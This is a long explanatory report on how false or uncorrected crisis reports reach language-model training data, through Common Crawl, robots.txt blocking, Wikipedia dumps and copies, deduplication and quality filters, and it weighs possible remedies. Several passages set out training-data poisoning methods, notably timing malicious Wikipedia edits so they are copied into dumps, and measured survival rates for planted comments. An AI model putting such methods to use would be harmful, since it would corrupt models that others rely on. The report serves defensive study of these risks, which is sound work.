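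Reisner's findings don't fit easily with an announcement made the same day by the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN. According to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* report, BREIN said Common Crawl was removing more than two million Dutch news articles. Common Crawl may have only been hiding the articles from its index, or it may not yet have started removing them from its files.

### The publishers' letters of 2026

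In its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), dated 29 April, the American trade body News/Media Alliance wrote that some of its members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier, without result. It asked Common Crawl to remove publishers' content swiftly on request and to forbid unauthorised use of the archive for AI. It also pointed out that Common Crawl's terms of use allow it to remove any crawled content at any time. The trade body attached a list of domains for Common Crawl's opt-out registry. According to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), 20 publishers backed the letter, including CNN, NBC and USA Today.

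In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. The group's main complaint was that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying with a publisher's instructions, then said after long delays that it could not because of the cost of solving the technical problems. The group's lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

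The publishers have made some progress on future crawling. By June, the registry included more than 900 news websites under the News/Media Alliance's entry. There is no comparable sign of progress on the old files. Common Crawl announced no deletions on its blog between the letters and November 2026, and its monthly crawls continued, with 2.16 billion pages in October's. Beginning with the April 2026 crawl, it has also put copies of its crawls on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Removing a page from a copied crawl would now mean deleting it from both Common Crawl's archive and Hugging Face.

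Even a complete deletion by Common Crawl would leave intact the corpora that developers have already made, which people have downloaded tens of millions of times, according to PPC Land. C4 and every private copy of it would still contain the text from 2019. Developers may also have other suppliers. In November 2026 the *New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers accused the browser company Brave of selling scraped news to AI developers, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*.

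A developer can remove text it has already collected if the owner later objects. The team behind Apertus, a Swiss model released in September 2025, removed content from its older web data when the owners had since opted out, according to Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*. The same method would work for false crisis reports if somebody kept a list of withdrawn articles and the developer removed them before training.

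### Which sites let the crawlers in

A publisher that cannot get old copies back can still ask crawlers not to fetch new articles. The usual way is a robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers that may not fetch a site's pages, though compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined how 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the ratings service Media Bias/Fact Check, use these files. The study checked them for 63 crawlers and other programs associated with AI, including CCBot.

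Of the reputable sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent barred at least one AI crawler from the entire site. The figure for misinformation sites was 9.1 per cent. The researchers then used snapshots from the Internet Archive to see how the rules had changed:

| Sites that bar the crawler from every page | September 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable, at least one AI crawler | 23% | nearly 60% |
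| Misinformation, at least one AI crawler | 4.6% | 9.2% |
| Reputable, CCBot | 4.8% | 48.2% |
| Misinformation, CCBot | 1.0% | 3.1% |

Corrections could therefore become scarcer in the crawls while fabrications remain. If 20 misinformation sites carried an invented story and 100 reputable sites refuted it, there would be five refutations for each copy. At the May 2025 rates for CCBot, the crawler could still fetch about 19 of the copies and 52 of the refutations, or fewer than three refutations for each copy. The site counts are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that CCBot fetches every page it is allowed to.

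Honest early errors are different because they often start at reputable sites. If the newspaper that published the bomb story blocks CCBot, the crawl misses both its first report and its correction. The crawl can then pick up the story only from open sites that copied it, and these may have copied only the first report.

The date a site starts blocking crawlers also matters. Suppose a newspaper published a mistaken report in 2022, when it still allowed CCBot, then blocked the crawler in 2024 and added a correction in 2025. The old crawl files contain the mistake, but CCBot cannot collect the correction. If the newspaper instead deleted the article and posted a notice in its place, CCBot could not collect the notice either.

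It is unknown how much any of this has changed training data. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied the rules that sites publish, but did not examine any corpus or check whether crawlers followed those rules. They cite earlier research finding that major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt if their operators promise to, but other crawlers may not.

Misinformation sites are also less open than their robots.txt files suggest. When the researchers requested home pages under the name of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, 25.6 per cent of the misinformation sites and 24.8 per cent of the reputable ones refused. When they used a second Anthropic name, reputable sites refused more often, at 18.0 per cent compared with 10.2 per cent of misinformation sites. Some sites probably use general defences against automated visitors, which would block AI crawlers even if robots.txt doesn't mention them.

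Licensing deals give AI developers access to some of the journalism that publishers block from crawlers. Piracy Monitor mentions an agreement between the *Guardian* and OpenAI that covers only articles from February 2025 onwards, and a *New York Times* deal reportedly worth at least $20 million a year. A publisher that supplies its articles directly could also supply its corrections. A developer with such a deal may well have better coverage of a big story than Common Crawl, and the robots.txt figures would not reflect that.

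Common Crawl cites a 2025 study which found that excluding sites that opt out barely reduces a model's general knowledge. That is plausible, since most general knowledge is repeated on thousands of other pages. But the cause of a ferry accident in a small harbour may appear on only three local sites. If all three block the crawler, the crawl may contain the false reports of a bomb but not the reports that the bow door caused the accident.

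## How false reports enter Wikipedia and its copies

Local news can reach a model through Wikipedia even if a crawler doesn't fetch the original reports. Volunteer editors summarise and cite the local press, and anyone can download the resulting articles in bulk. Early mistakes in the press can reach models the same way.

### Writing an article during the event

On 6 January 2021, the day a crowd stormed the US Capitol, an editor started a short Wikipedia article at 1.34 pm titled "January 2021 Donald Trump rally". The crowd broke into the building shortly after 2 pm, and someone added the break-in to the article at 2.33 pm. White (2021) estimates in *2021 Storming the US Capital* that editors saved a change every ten seconds at the peak. Many more attempts failed because two people were changing the same text at once.

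*Black Lives Matter in Wikipedia* (2016) cites earlier research that found editors create articles within minutes of major disasters and change how they work together to keep up.

Wikipedia requires editors to rely on published sources, which in the first hours of a crisis are early press reports. If an editor had started an article on the *Maren Lund* on the evening it sank, the only source would have been the local story about a bomb, and citing it would have followed the rules. An editor who doubted the story would have had nothing to cite against it. After the Bondi attack, even CBS News repeated the claim about the wrong Naveed Akram.

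Editors who wait for confirmation can also keep out true reports. When the celebrity site TMZ correctly reported Michael Jackson's death before any official confirmation, editors around the world repeatedly changed the article's tense, the date of death and the circumstances, then changed them back. According to *MJ no more* (2013), this edit war led to caching problems that took Wikipedia down.

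Administrators can protect an article, which stops some or all users from editing it. This keeps vandals out but also makes it harder for ordinary readers to fix mistakes. White describes how, after the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, volunteers protected his biography from abusive edits within 24 hours and deleted the abuse within minutes or seconds. Someone also created a page about Kirk's widow, Erika Kirk, soon after the killing, and Fox News reported that it was locked while editors debated deleting it for lack of independent coverage.

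### How long false claims last

The largest study of how long false material survives on Wikipedia is about hoax articles, which describe people, places or events that don't exist. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 articles that editors of the English Wikipedia had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. They measured survival from when a trusted editor first checked the page, which happens within an hour for 80 per cent of new articles. Editors flagged 90 per cent of the hoaxes within an hour of that check and 92 per cent within a day, but 1 per cent lasted more than a year.

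A hoax that survives its first day has a 50 per cent chance of lasting at least another month and an 18 per cent chance of lasting at least another year. About 4 per cent of the hoaxes in the study, or nearly 850 articles, survived for more than a month. The true survival times are probably longer, because the study could include only hoaxes that someone eventually found.

A false crisis report is more likely to be one wrong sentence in an article about a real event than a whole hoax article. Kumar and colleagues left such sentences out of their study because Wikipedia has no way to tag a single false fact in a mostly correct article. A small test suggests that these sentences last longer than whole hoaxes. Kohs, a critic of Wikipedia, planted errors in real articles, and half were still there more than two months later, including one in the article on inflammation, according to IOL's *Hoax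 lasts 9 years 9 months 3 days*.

Articles on breaking news get much closer attention than the one on inflammation. Earlier research that *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (2017) describes found that they attract more editors. But attention may also attract hoaxers. Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, examined traffic to the pages that a new article links to, in the seven days before and after its creation:

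relative change = (traffic before − traffic after) / (traffic before + traffic after)

If the median falls from 300 views before the article was created to 100 afterward, the value is 0.5, so most of the interest came before. The 83 hoaxes tended to have higher values than genuine articles created on the same days, which fits the idea that a surge of interest in a topic leads people to invent things about it. However, the hoaxes came from a list of notable cases that had either escaped notice for over a month or made the news, so the result may not hold for ordinary hoaxes.

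Hoax articles would be hard for a filter to detect from their text. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a collection of 311 hoaxes, finds that they follow Wikipedia's guidelines and structure and closely resemble genuine articles in style. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, people shown a hoax beside a genuine article identified the hoax 66 per cent of the time. A classifier was right on 86 per cent of the same pairs, but it relied partly on the creator's editing record and the number of other articles that mentioned the subject, information that training corpora usually leave out.

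### One moment, copied for years

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, regularly publishes snapshots of all its articles, called dumps. Corpus builders usually take Wikipedia's text from a dump, although general web crawls also pick up individual articles. If an editor fixes an error an hour after the article is copied for a dump, the error stays in that dump and in every corpus built from it.

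With one dump a month, an error that is live for an hour has about a 1 in 720 chance of being there when the program copies the page. But if editors correct a thousand such errors in a month, on average one or two will end up in the dump. An error that lasts ten days has a 1 in 3 chance of being copied.

Some corpora reuse the same Wikipedia dump for years. Ettinger and colleagues report that the Wikipedia text in the training data for Olmo 3, a model released in late 2025, dates from March 2023. If an event was breaking news that month, this part of the corpus has its article only as it stood when the dump was made. The software that prepared the text also removed Wikipedia's markup. Editors flag a suspected hoax by adding a template to that markup, so a flagged article would probably enter the corpus without its warning.

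Someone who wanted to plant a false claim could try to time the edit so that it was copied before anyone reversed it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that the Foundation's copying schedule was regular enough for an outsider to estimate when the program would reach a given article. In 18 months of edits to the English Wikipedia, roughly 35 per cent of reversals came more than half an hour after the edit, which left many bad edits up long enough to be copied. The researchers estimated that malicious edits to 6.5 per cent of English articles could have reached a dump. Most of the other language editions they examined were more exposed, with a median of 8.2 per cent.

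These figures describe an opportunity for attackers in 2022, but the researchers thought that blocks and limits on editing would prevent anyone from reaching such numbers. They edited nothing themselves and knew of no real attack of this kind on a large training set. They notified Wikipedia and suggested copying articles in random order, or holding back new edits until trusted editors had time to undo bad ones.

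The Foundation has since changed how it makes dumps. Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a January 2026 decision to stop the mid-month dumps and publish files from a new, more stable system. The new system exports articles from a central table of page histories, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025). Neither page mentions the timing weakness, so the changes were apparently made for other reasons. An engineer wrote that there was no plan to stop the old system from producing its main file of current articles, so the 2023 finding may still apply to some downloads. Halving the number of dumps gives an error fewer chances to be copied, but any error that gets in stays in the latest dump for twice as long.

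### How a claim becomes its own source

Some errors become harder to remove because the press copies them from Wikipedia. Circular sourcing usually happens as follows:

1. Someone adds a claim to an article without a source.
2. A reporter on a deadline copies the claim into a news story and doesn't mention Wikipedia.
3. Another editor questions the claim, and someone finds the news story and cites it as proof.
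4. Other journalists now find the claim in both places and take this for independent confirmation.

On the evening of 8 February 2009, as Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg was about to become Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user added an invented "Wilhelm" to his long list of first names on German Wikipedia. News outlets, including Spiegel Online and the tabloid *Bild*, then published the list with the false name. When Wikipedia editors asked for evidence, somebody cited Spiegel Online. The user revealed the prank on 10 February.

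Readers can detect a loop like this from the dates in the article's revision history, because the edit is older than any news story that supports it. They can't do this with a corpus that omits those dates and contains only the encyclopedia article and several news stories that agree with it.

Slower loops can involve books. "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal god, had a Wikipedia article for almost ten years, until March 2015. Kumar and colleagues note that by then at least one nonfiction book had listed him as a real god. An editor looking for a source could have cited that book in good faith.

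An unreliable site can also gain credibility when Wikipedia cites it. The Pravda network is a large group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material, much of it from Telegram channels. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the Finnish company CheckFirst found 1,907 links to these sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Russian edition had 922, the Ukrainian 580 and the English 133. Many were in biographies and in chronologies of the war in Ukraine, which editors write as events unfold.

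DFRLab interprets the pattern as a strategic effort to shape the historical record, but the counts alone don't establish that. An editor who searches for a minor event in Crimea may find few other reports and cite whatever comes up, and a link to an unreliable site can support a true statement. DFRLab also showed that chatbots displayed Pravda articles to users without a warning. The chatbots appeared to retrieve those articles while answering, so the test doesn't show that the Wikipedia links changed any model's weights.

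Even if those links were removed, the network's claims could still reach Wikipedia through respectable outlets that link to it. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) identified 919 sites that had linked to the network in a year and reviewed one page from each of the 303 that publish in English. On 81 per cent of those pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as credible. They included pages from *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*. A Wikipedia editor who would reject a Pravda site might well accept one of these outlets. ISD didn't trace any claim from them into Wikipedia, so this route is possible but unconfirmed.

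### Mirrors, translations and Grokipedia

Correcting a Wikipedia article does not correct its copies. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* lists static copies for offline reading, outside sites that mirror its dumps, and backups of defunct wikis, including one about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial data service, has made a machine-learning dataset from a snapshot of the English and French editions and updated the dataset in May 2026. The Foundation also publishes full revision histories. A developer who trained on those would include false versions that editors had undone, but training corpora normally use only the current text.

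Translations are separate articles, so if a Spanish-speaking editor translates the *Maren Lund* article on the first evening, somebody has to correct the Spanish version separately. Smaller editions have fewer people to notice the error. An editor could also record "cause: bombing" as a single entry in Wikidata, the Foundation's database of facts, without any of the doubts expressed in the article. Programs could then reuse that entry in many languages.

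AI-written encyclopedias are a newer kind of copy. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes Grok, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of them within three days and compared them with Wikipedia. (Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise but did this study independently.) About 56 per cent carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these were very similar to the originals. Some articles without the notice also contained copied text. The entry on an Indian power station, for example, repeated Wikipedia's wording, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

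Readers would have had trouble tracing that sentence to its source, because only the adapted articles had a public log of Grok's changes.

Grokipedia also used weaker sources, according to ratings by Wikipedia's own editors:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

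Wikipedia has an obvious advantage on a scale that its own editors devised, but separate ratings that combine several outside assessments of news sites gave a similar result. By those ratings, 27.4 per cent of Wikipedia's citations went to higher-quality sites, against 21.3 per cent of Grokipedia's.

The difference remained a year later. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), which compared 200 pairs of articles on core topics from September 2026, finds that Grokipedia still cites fewer sources per thousand words than Wikipedia, and a smaller share of news and academic work. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sources than among Wikipedia's, but the most-cited sites can differ from the overall balance of citations. In both studies, Grokipedia relies less on news. For a breaking event, this helps only if better sources replace it, and Triedman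 and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia made more use of social media and other user-written sites.

A full download of the October 2025 version of Grokipedia is now public on Hugging Face, so developers can train on it, including any errors xAI has since corrected.

### How much Wikipedia counts in training

Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern training corpus by volume. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together account for 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents (0.067 per cent) in the pool for Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. They made up 0.04 per cent of the tokens in the final pretraining mix. The mix included 2.5 billion of their 3.7 billion available tokens, so a Wikipedia passage appeared less than once on average, while the best-scoring web text was repeated.

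Other developers have given Wikipedia much more weight. It made up 3 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but only about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens collected, DFRLab notes. Google's earlier model BERT took more than 75 per cent of its training words from Wikipedia, according to Carlini and colleagues. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, had a second, shorter stage of training on selected text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up between 3.6 and 7.1 per cent of that stage, depending on its length, and that in the longest version the model was trained on them four times. Some developers also use Wikipedia as an example of good writing when they build quality filters, so its style influences which other pages are included in the training data.

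The extra weight applies to corrections as well as errors, and Wikipedia is one of the better places for catching errors. A newspaper may never update its first report, but Wikipedia editors keep revising the article on a major event for years. Every dump made after a correction contains the corrected text, often with a sentence explaining what early reports got wrong. Wikipedia also keeps every ordinary edit in a public history, with its time and author, so nobody can quietly rewrite an article the way a news site can, though administrators sometimes hide abusive edits or delete whole articles.

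Some developers receive Wikipedia's text with additional warnings from Wikimedia Enterprise, which announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity in January 2026. Its *What is Breaking News* describes a marker for articles about events that are probably newsworthy and still developing. A second feature estimates how likely editors are to undo the latest edit, so customers can wait for the next version, according to its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*.

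That score would probably catch vandalism more easily than the false report of a bomb on the *Maren Lund*, which an experienced editor might have added with a proper citation to a local newspaper. The breaking-news marker is more useful here because it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting an error. A developer could leave out marked articles until the next monthly dump, and by then the investigators would have found the faulty bow door.

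## What data filters remove and what they let through

Outside Wikipedia, almost no page carries a warning that its subject is still developing. Once a crawler has stored a false report, it goes through only general-purpose filters, which developers built to remove spam, page clutter and repeated text. Three open corpora, FineWeb, Dolma 3 (used to train Olmo 3) and DCLM-Baseline, have published descriptions of what their filters measure. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, assembled DCLM-Baseline after 416 experiments with different training sets.

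### Addresses, layout and language

The blocklists filter pages only by address. FineWeb's covers adult sites, and Dolma 3's also covers spam. The fake Daily Aus site would probably have passed both, since it was only hours old when it published the Crabtree story.

The next step is text extraction. Li and colleagues trained models on the output of two extractors and on the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, the models scored 24.1 and 24.5 with the extractors and 20.7 with Common Crawl's text. Developers therefore have good reason to use an extractor that removes clutter, but it may also remove a correction notice that appears in a box beside the article.

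The rule-based checks deal with the form of the text. To set FineWeb's, Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of the same crawl and looked for values that were typical of the worse one. The rules they chose drop a page in any of these cases:

- no more than 12 per cent of its lines end in punctuation
- at least 10 per cent of its characters are in repeated lines
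- at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters

A fluent hoax passes all of these filters, while a casualty list or a live blog full of one-line updates may fail. Most pipelines also drop very short pages. If a publisher replaces a false story with a two-sentence withdrawal notice, the notice may well be dropped for length even though the story was not. A notice of several paragraphs would be more likely to reach a corpus.

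FineWeb also removes pages that score below 0.65 on a classifier that detects English. This filter excludes Spanish and German fact-checks of an English hoax but not the hoax itself.

### How deduplication treats a copied report

FineWeb finds near-duplicates with a technique called MinHash. The program breaks each page into every run of five consecutive words and defines the similarity of two pages, J, as the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both together. Comparing every pair of pages directly would take far too long. Instead, the program applies 112 hash functions to each page's runs and keeps the smallest value from each function. Two pages have the same smallest value with probability J. The program sorts the 112 values into 14 sets of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight values match in any set:

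P(grouped) = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

| Similarity J | Chance that the program groups the pages |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.9 | more than 99.9% |

Syndicated copies that differ only in their headers and footers usually share most of their five-word runs, so deduplication may reduce a false report on 300 sites to one document per crawl. This helps if the number of repetitions affects what a model learns. Reworded versions remain in the data because they share few five-word runs with the original.

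The formula also shows that the program can easily group a corrected article with uncorrected copies. Suppose an editor replaces a wrong surname in four places in a 300-word article. Each replacement changes five runs, so the two versions share about 276 of 316 distinct runs, and J is 0.87. The program has a 99.7 per cent probability of grouping them, and which surname stays in FineWeb is then a matter of chance.

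If version A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into one group, even if A and C have little in common. If a site gradually changes the cause in its story about the *Maren Lund*, the invented ferry, from a bomb to a faulty bow door, the corpus could therefore end up with only the first version.

Dolma 3 keeps the newest page in each group of near-duplicates, but Ettinger and colleagues first split their collection into 32 parts and looked for these groups only within each part. If they split it at random, 30 slightly different copies of a story would fall into about 20 of the parts, and a corrected version could replace only the copies in its own part.

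Their last deduplication step removes repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words), leaving at least one copy of each. It also removes short stretches of text between two repeated passages. This step could therefore delete a one-line correction in the middle of a widely copied article while leaving a copy of the mistaken passages elsewhere in the corpus.

### Quality scores and rewriting

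DCLM-Baseline's quality filter is a small classifier that compares web pages with examples of good answers. The examples came from a set of instructions with responses and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language. The team kept the 10 per cent of pages that scored highest. A model trained on those pages scored 41.0 on the test tasks, compared with 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles.

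Truth has some indirect influence on the filter, because the developers chose it by test results and some of the tests reward factual knowledge. A filter that favours pages with sound physics or history may do well for that reason. But the tests have no questions about why a ferry sank last month. The classifier works from words and pairs of words, so a clear explanation of how a bomb sank the *Maren Lund* should score about as well as one about the bow door.

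In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3's filter, an older one of this kind, on American high-school newspapers. It was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to factuality. The study tested only one filter, but newer classifiers also judge pages by their resemblance to chosen examples.

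FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus drawn from FineWeb, instead selects pages for their educational value. A language model graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, mainly for their value at school level, and a classifier learned to predict those grades. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 reduced the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Breaking news probably scores low, so the filter may remove many false crisis reports, but it would also remove true ones.

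A high score can also partly undo deduplication. Dolma 3 repeats its highest-scoring pages, so if a false report scored well enough, the one copy left after deduplication could become seven.

Some developers then use a language model to rewrite pages or turn them into questions. Olmo 3's second training stage includes 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that a model generated from Wikipedia passages. If a passage gives the wrong cause for an accident, the generated answer will probably repeat it.

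In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting web pages removed planted gibberish much more often than planted claims that sounded plausible. They had a language model paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia, one paragraph at a time, and used another model to check whether the planted text had survived. Random characters survived in only 1.2 per cent of pages, while claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of 300 pages.

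A news story's main claim might survive more often than these planted claims, since it usually appears in the headline and several paragraphs. Rewriting a story one paragraph at a time also risks leaving errors uncorrected, because the model rewrites the opening without access to the correction at the end.

### How much comment text survives

The 0.13 per cent inclusion rate for planted comments comes from a method that Graf and colleagues call HALFLIFE. It multiplies three measured proportions:

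0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

In a sample of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl collection, 3.4 per cent (0.034) had a comment section. The researchers replaced existing comments with test text in stored copies of pages, then ran the extractor used for Dolma 3. The test text appeared in the output 71.9 per cent of the time (0.719).

The last figure, 0.055, is the proportion of those pages that passed Dolma 3's filters. The rule-based checks passed 28.8 per cent, the English filter passed 40.4 per cent of what remained, and the quality filter passed 47.1 per cent of the rest. Deduplication made no difference. Pages with their original comments passed slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The small difference makes sense if the results depended mostly on the rest of the page, because the test texts were so short.

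The 3.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to a news article, and extractors should keep more than 71.9 per cent because the report is the page's main text. The English filter is also less likely to remove an English newspaper's pages. If it passed every page and the other two rates stayed the same, about 14 per cent would survive filtering instead of 5.5 per cent. The rate may be higher for a competent newsroom's pages and lower for pages crowded with headlines and short captions.

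The comment figure is uncertain. The researchers tested one pipeline on stored pages and posted nothing on live sites, where moderators and spam protection would have stopped some comments. Commercial developers may also crawl and filter differently. The study's method is more useful than its final percentage, because someone could run the same test on archived first reports of real disasters, testing those that proved true separately from those that proved false.

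### Propaganda pages in NVIDIA's corpus

An audit of a finished corpus can show what got through without simulating each step. *The Digital Poisoners*, an undated blog post by Brandizzi, describes a search for pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. Brandizzi compiled a list of 306 domains, partly from a DFRLab list, and searched for them in 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024, then in Nemotron, a training corpus from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

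NVIDIA sorts its Nemotron training data by quality. The low-quality part had 6,920 matching documents, or 2 per million, and the high-quality part had 21,998, or 30 per million. The rate was about 15 times as high in the high-quality part, which developers would be more likely to use.

These are counts of domains, not of false statements. Brandizzi compared the text of the Common Crawl matches with typical propaganda phrases and classified only about 2.68 per cent as hardcore propaganda. If the same proportion held in Nemotron's high-quality part, that part would contain about 590 such documents out of more than 700 million. The other matches could include slanted or false reports that the comparison missed.

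The list may also have caught the wrong sites. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and both a long-established Slovak daily and a leading Ukrainian news site use it in their names. In Brandizzi's analysis, which did not cover English, 34 per cent of the matches were in Ukrainian and 34 per cent in Slovak. The counts also include thousands of documents from 2013. Matches from ordinary newspapers could explain both the languages and the dates, although the network does target readers in Ukraine and Slovakia.

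News prose of every kind is probably more common in the high-quality part of Nemotron because it is grammatical and well organised, so the gap between the two parts doesn't show that the quality filter favours propaganda. A fair test would be to calculate the same ratio for reputable news sites. If they were also 15 times as common in the high-quality part, the filter would be treating the Pravda network much like other news. That would fit what is known about quality classifiers, and it would mean that a high-quality label offers little protection against well-written false reports.

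### Removing a topic and removing a claim

Filtering can keep knowledge out of a model when a developer knows what to look for. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on areas of biology that someone might misuse. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then removed every pretraining page containing at least two of them, which was 8.42 per cent of the pages.

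A short final stage of training used better-quality text. For one version of the model, the researchers also applied the word list to this text, which removed 9.36 per cent of the documents. For another version, a classifier checked each document the word list had flagged and restored the harmless ones, which lowered the share removed to 4.96 per cent. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model.

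The filtered models did no better than chance when judging possible answers to questions about the removed material one at a time. Their general test results did not suffer. They still lacked most of the knowledge after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of the missing subject, which suggests that it was absent rather than hidden. But when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage that contained the answer, the models could use it. Likewise, filtering a false report out of training does not stop an assistant from repeating it after finding it in a web search.

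O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, and less well on general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The claim that a bomb sank the *Maren Lund* is precise and comes from few documents, so in principle a filter could remove it completely.

Those documents are hard to find in practice. Specialist biology has its own vocabulary, but the false story, the accurate story and the fact-check of the *Maren Lund* all mention a ferry, a harbour, a bomb and investigators. Removing every page with the ship's name would keep the model from learning about the sinking. That might be acceptable for one obscure accident, especially if the assistant can search the web, but it would be a poor way to handle a war. False crisis reports in general also share no vocabulary that distinguishes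 them from ordinary news.

### Blocking sources

The simplest remedy is to add unreliable sites to the address blocklist. This takes little computing time. Brandizzi's search of 29.1 billion documents took 1,482 processor-hours, or about a day on a 64-core server. Blocking works best against sites that exist to publish fabrications.

A blocklist compiled before an attack will miss a site registered that evening. Developers can largely avoid this problem by updating the list just before training, when fact-checkers have had months to identify the site. But even an updated list won't catch copies on other sites. Blocking thedailyaus.world would have removed the original Crabtree article but none of the social media posts, retellings or chatbot answers that repeated it.

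Blocking entire domains is also imprecise. If only 2.68 per cent of the documents on a list's domains are hardcore propaganda, blocking those domains removes about 36 other documents for each hardcore propaganda document. Some of those will be true early reports from places that few other outlets cover. Matching on names also causes errors, since a rule that blocked every address containing "pravda" would remove independent newspapers.

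Blocking sources is least suited to honest errors, because a developer who blocked every newspaper that had ever printed a wrong name or cause on the first night of a crisis would lose nearly all newspapers.

### Weighting sources by reliability

Developers can instead change how often pages from a source appear in training. Suppose 30 pages on poorly rated sites repeat an invented claim and 10 pages on well-rated sites refute it. If the developer keeps one in five of the poorly rated pages and uses the well-rated ones twice, the model trains on about 6 copies of the claim and 20 refutations. Ettinger and colleagues have already sorted web text into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality and chosen how often to repeat each group. Developers could add a reliability rating in the same way.

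Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, but they have not tested the idea. In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues kept only the top 20 per cent of pages by PageRank, a measure of how prominent a page is in the web's network of links. The resulting model scored 26.1 on the test tasks, compared with 27.5 without the extra filter. PageRank doesn't measure reliability, but the result suggests that choosing pages by the standing of their source can make a model slightly worse in other ways.

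Ratings are also scarce. The study of news sites' crawler rules used one of the larger rating services and covered 4,079 sites, a tiny part of the web. The developer must choose a default weight for unrated sites, including most local papers and blogs. A low default could remove the only reports from people in a flooded valley, while a high one would let a new hoax site through.

Ratings also reflect the raters' own judgements. In a war, officials and news outlets on both sides may publish false claims, and a rater who distrusts only one side will leave the other's errors in the corpus. Several independent rating services would reduce this bias, but they may all know more about large English-language outlets than about others.

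Even perfect site ratings would do little about the bomb story. The local paper that blamed a bomb also blamed the bow door two days later, so doubling the paper's weight doubles the weight of both stories and leaves their ratio unchanged. A site's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of a story that a reporter filed 40 minutes after hearing a bang.

### Checking individual claims

Unlike the other filters, a claim checker would check whether a page's statements are true. It would extract them and compare them with evidence, such as fact-checks or official findings. The developer could then drop the page, remove the false sentence or keep the page with a warning.

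It is now practical to read this much text. Ettinger and colleagues used a language model to look for private information on the first page of about 156 million PDF documents. The two-stage method from *Deep Ignorance* would reduce the work further by first running a quick search for names and places, then reading only the pages it finds more closely. But determining what sank a ship is much harder than checking whether a page contains a bank account number.

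Narrowing the search first also prevents many mistakes. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains a false crisis claim, and a checker catches 90 per cent of these pages but wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. In a million pages, it would catch 90 of the 100 bad pages and flag nearly 10,000 good ones. If the developer first selects pages about a particular event, and 20 per cent of these are false, the same checker would flag 180 false pages and 8 good ones in every thousand. The error rates are invented, but when false reports are rare, even an accurate checker can flag more good pages than bad ones.

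The checker also needs something to compare claims with, and many ordinary early errors never get a fact-check. Counting reports doesn't solve this, because 30 copies of the bomb story would outnumber three original articles about the bow door. An older language model can't check the claims from memory either, because it was trained before the accident.

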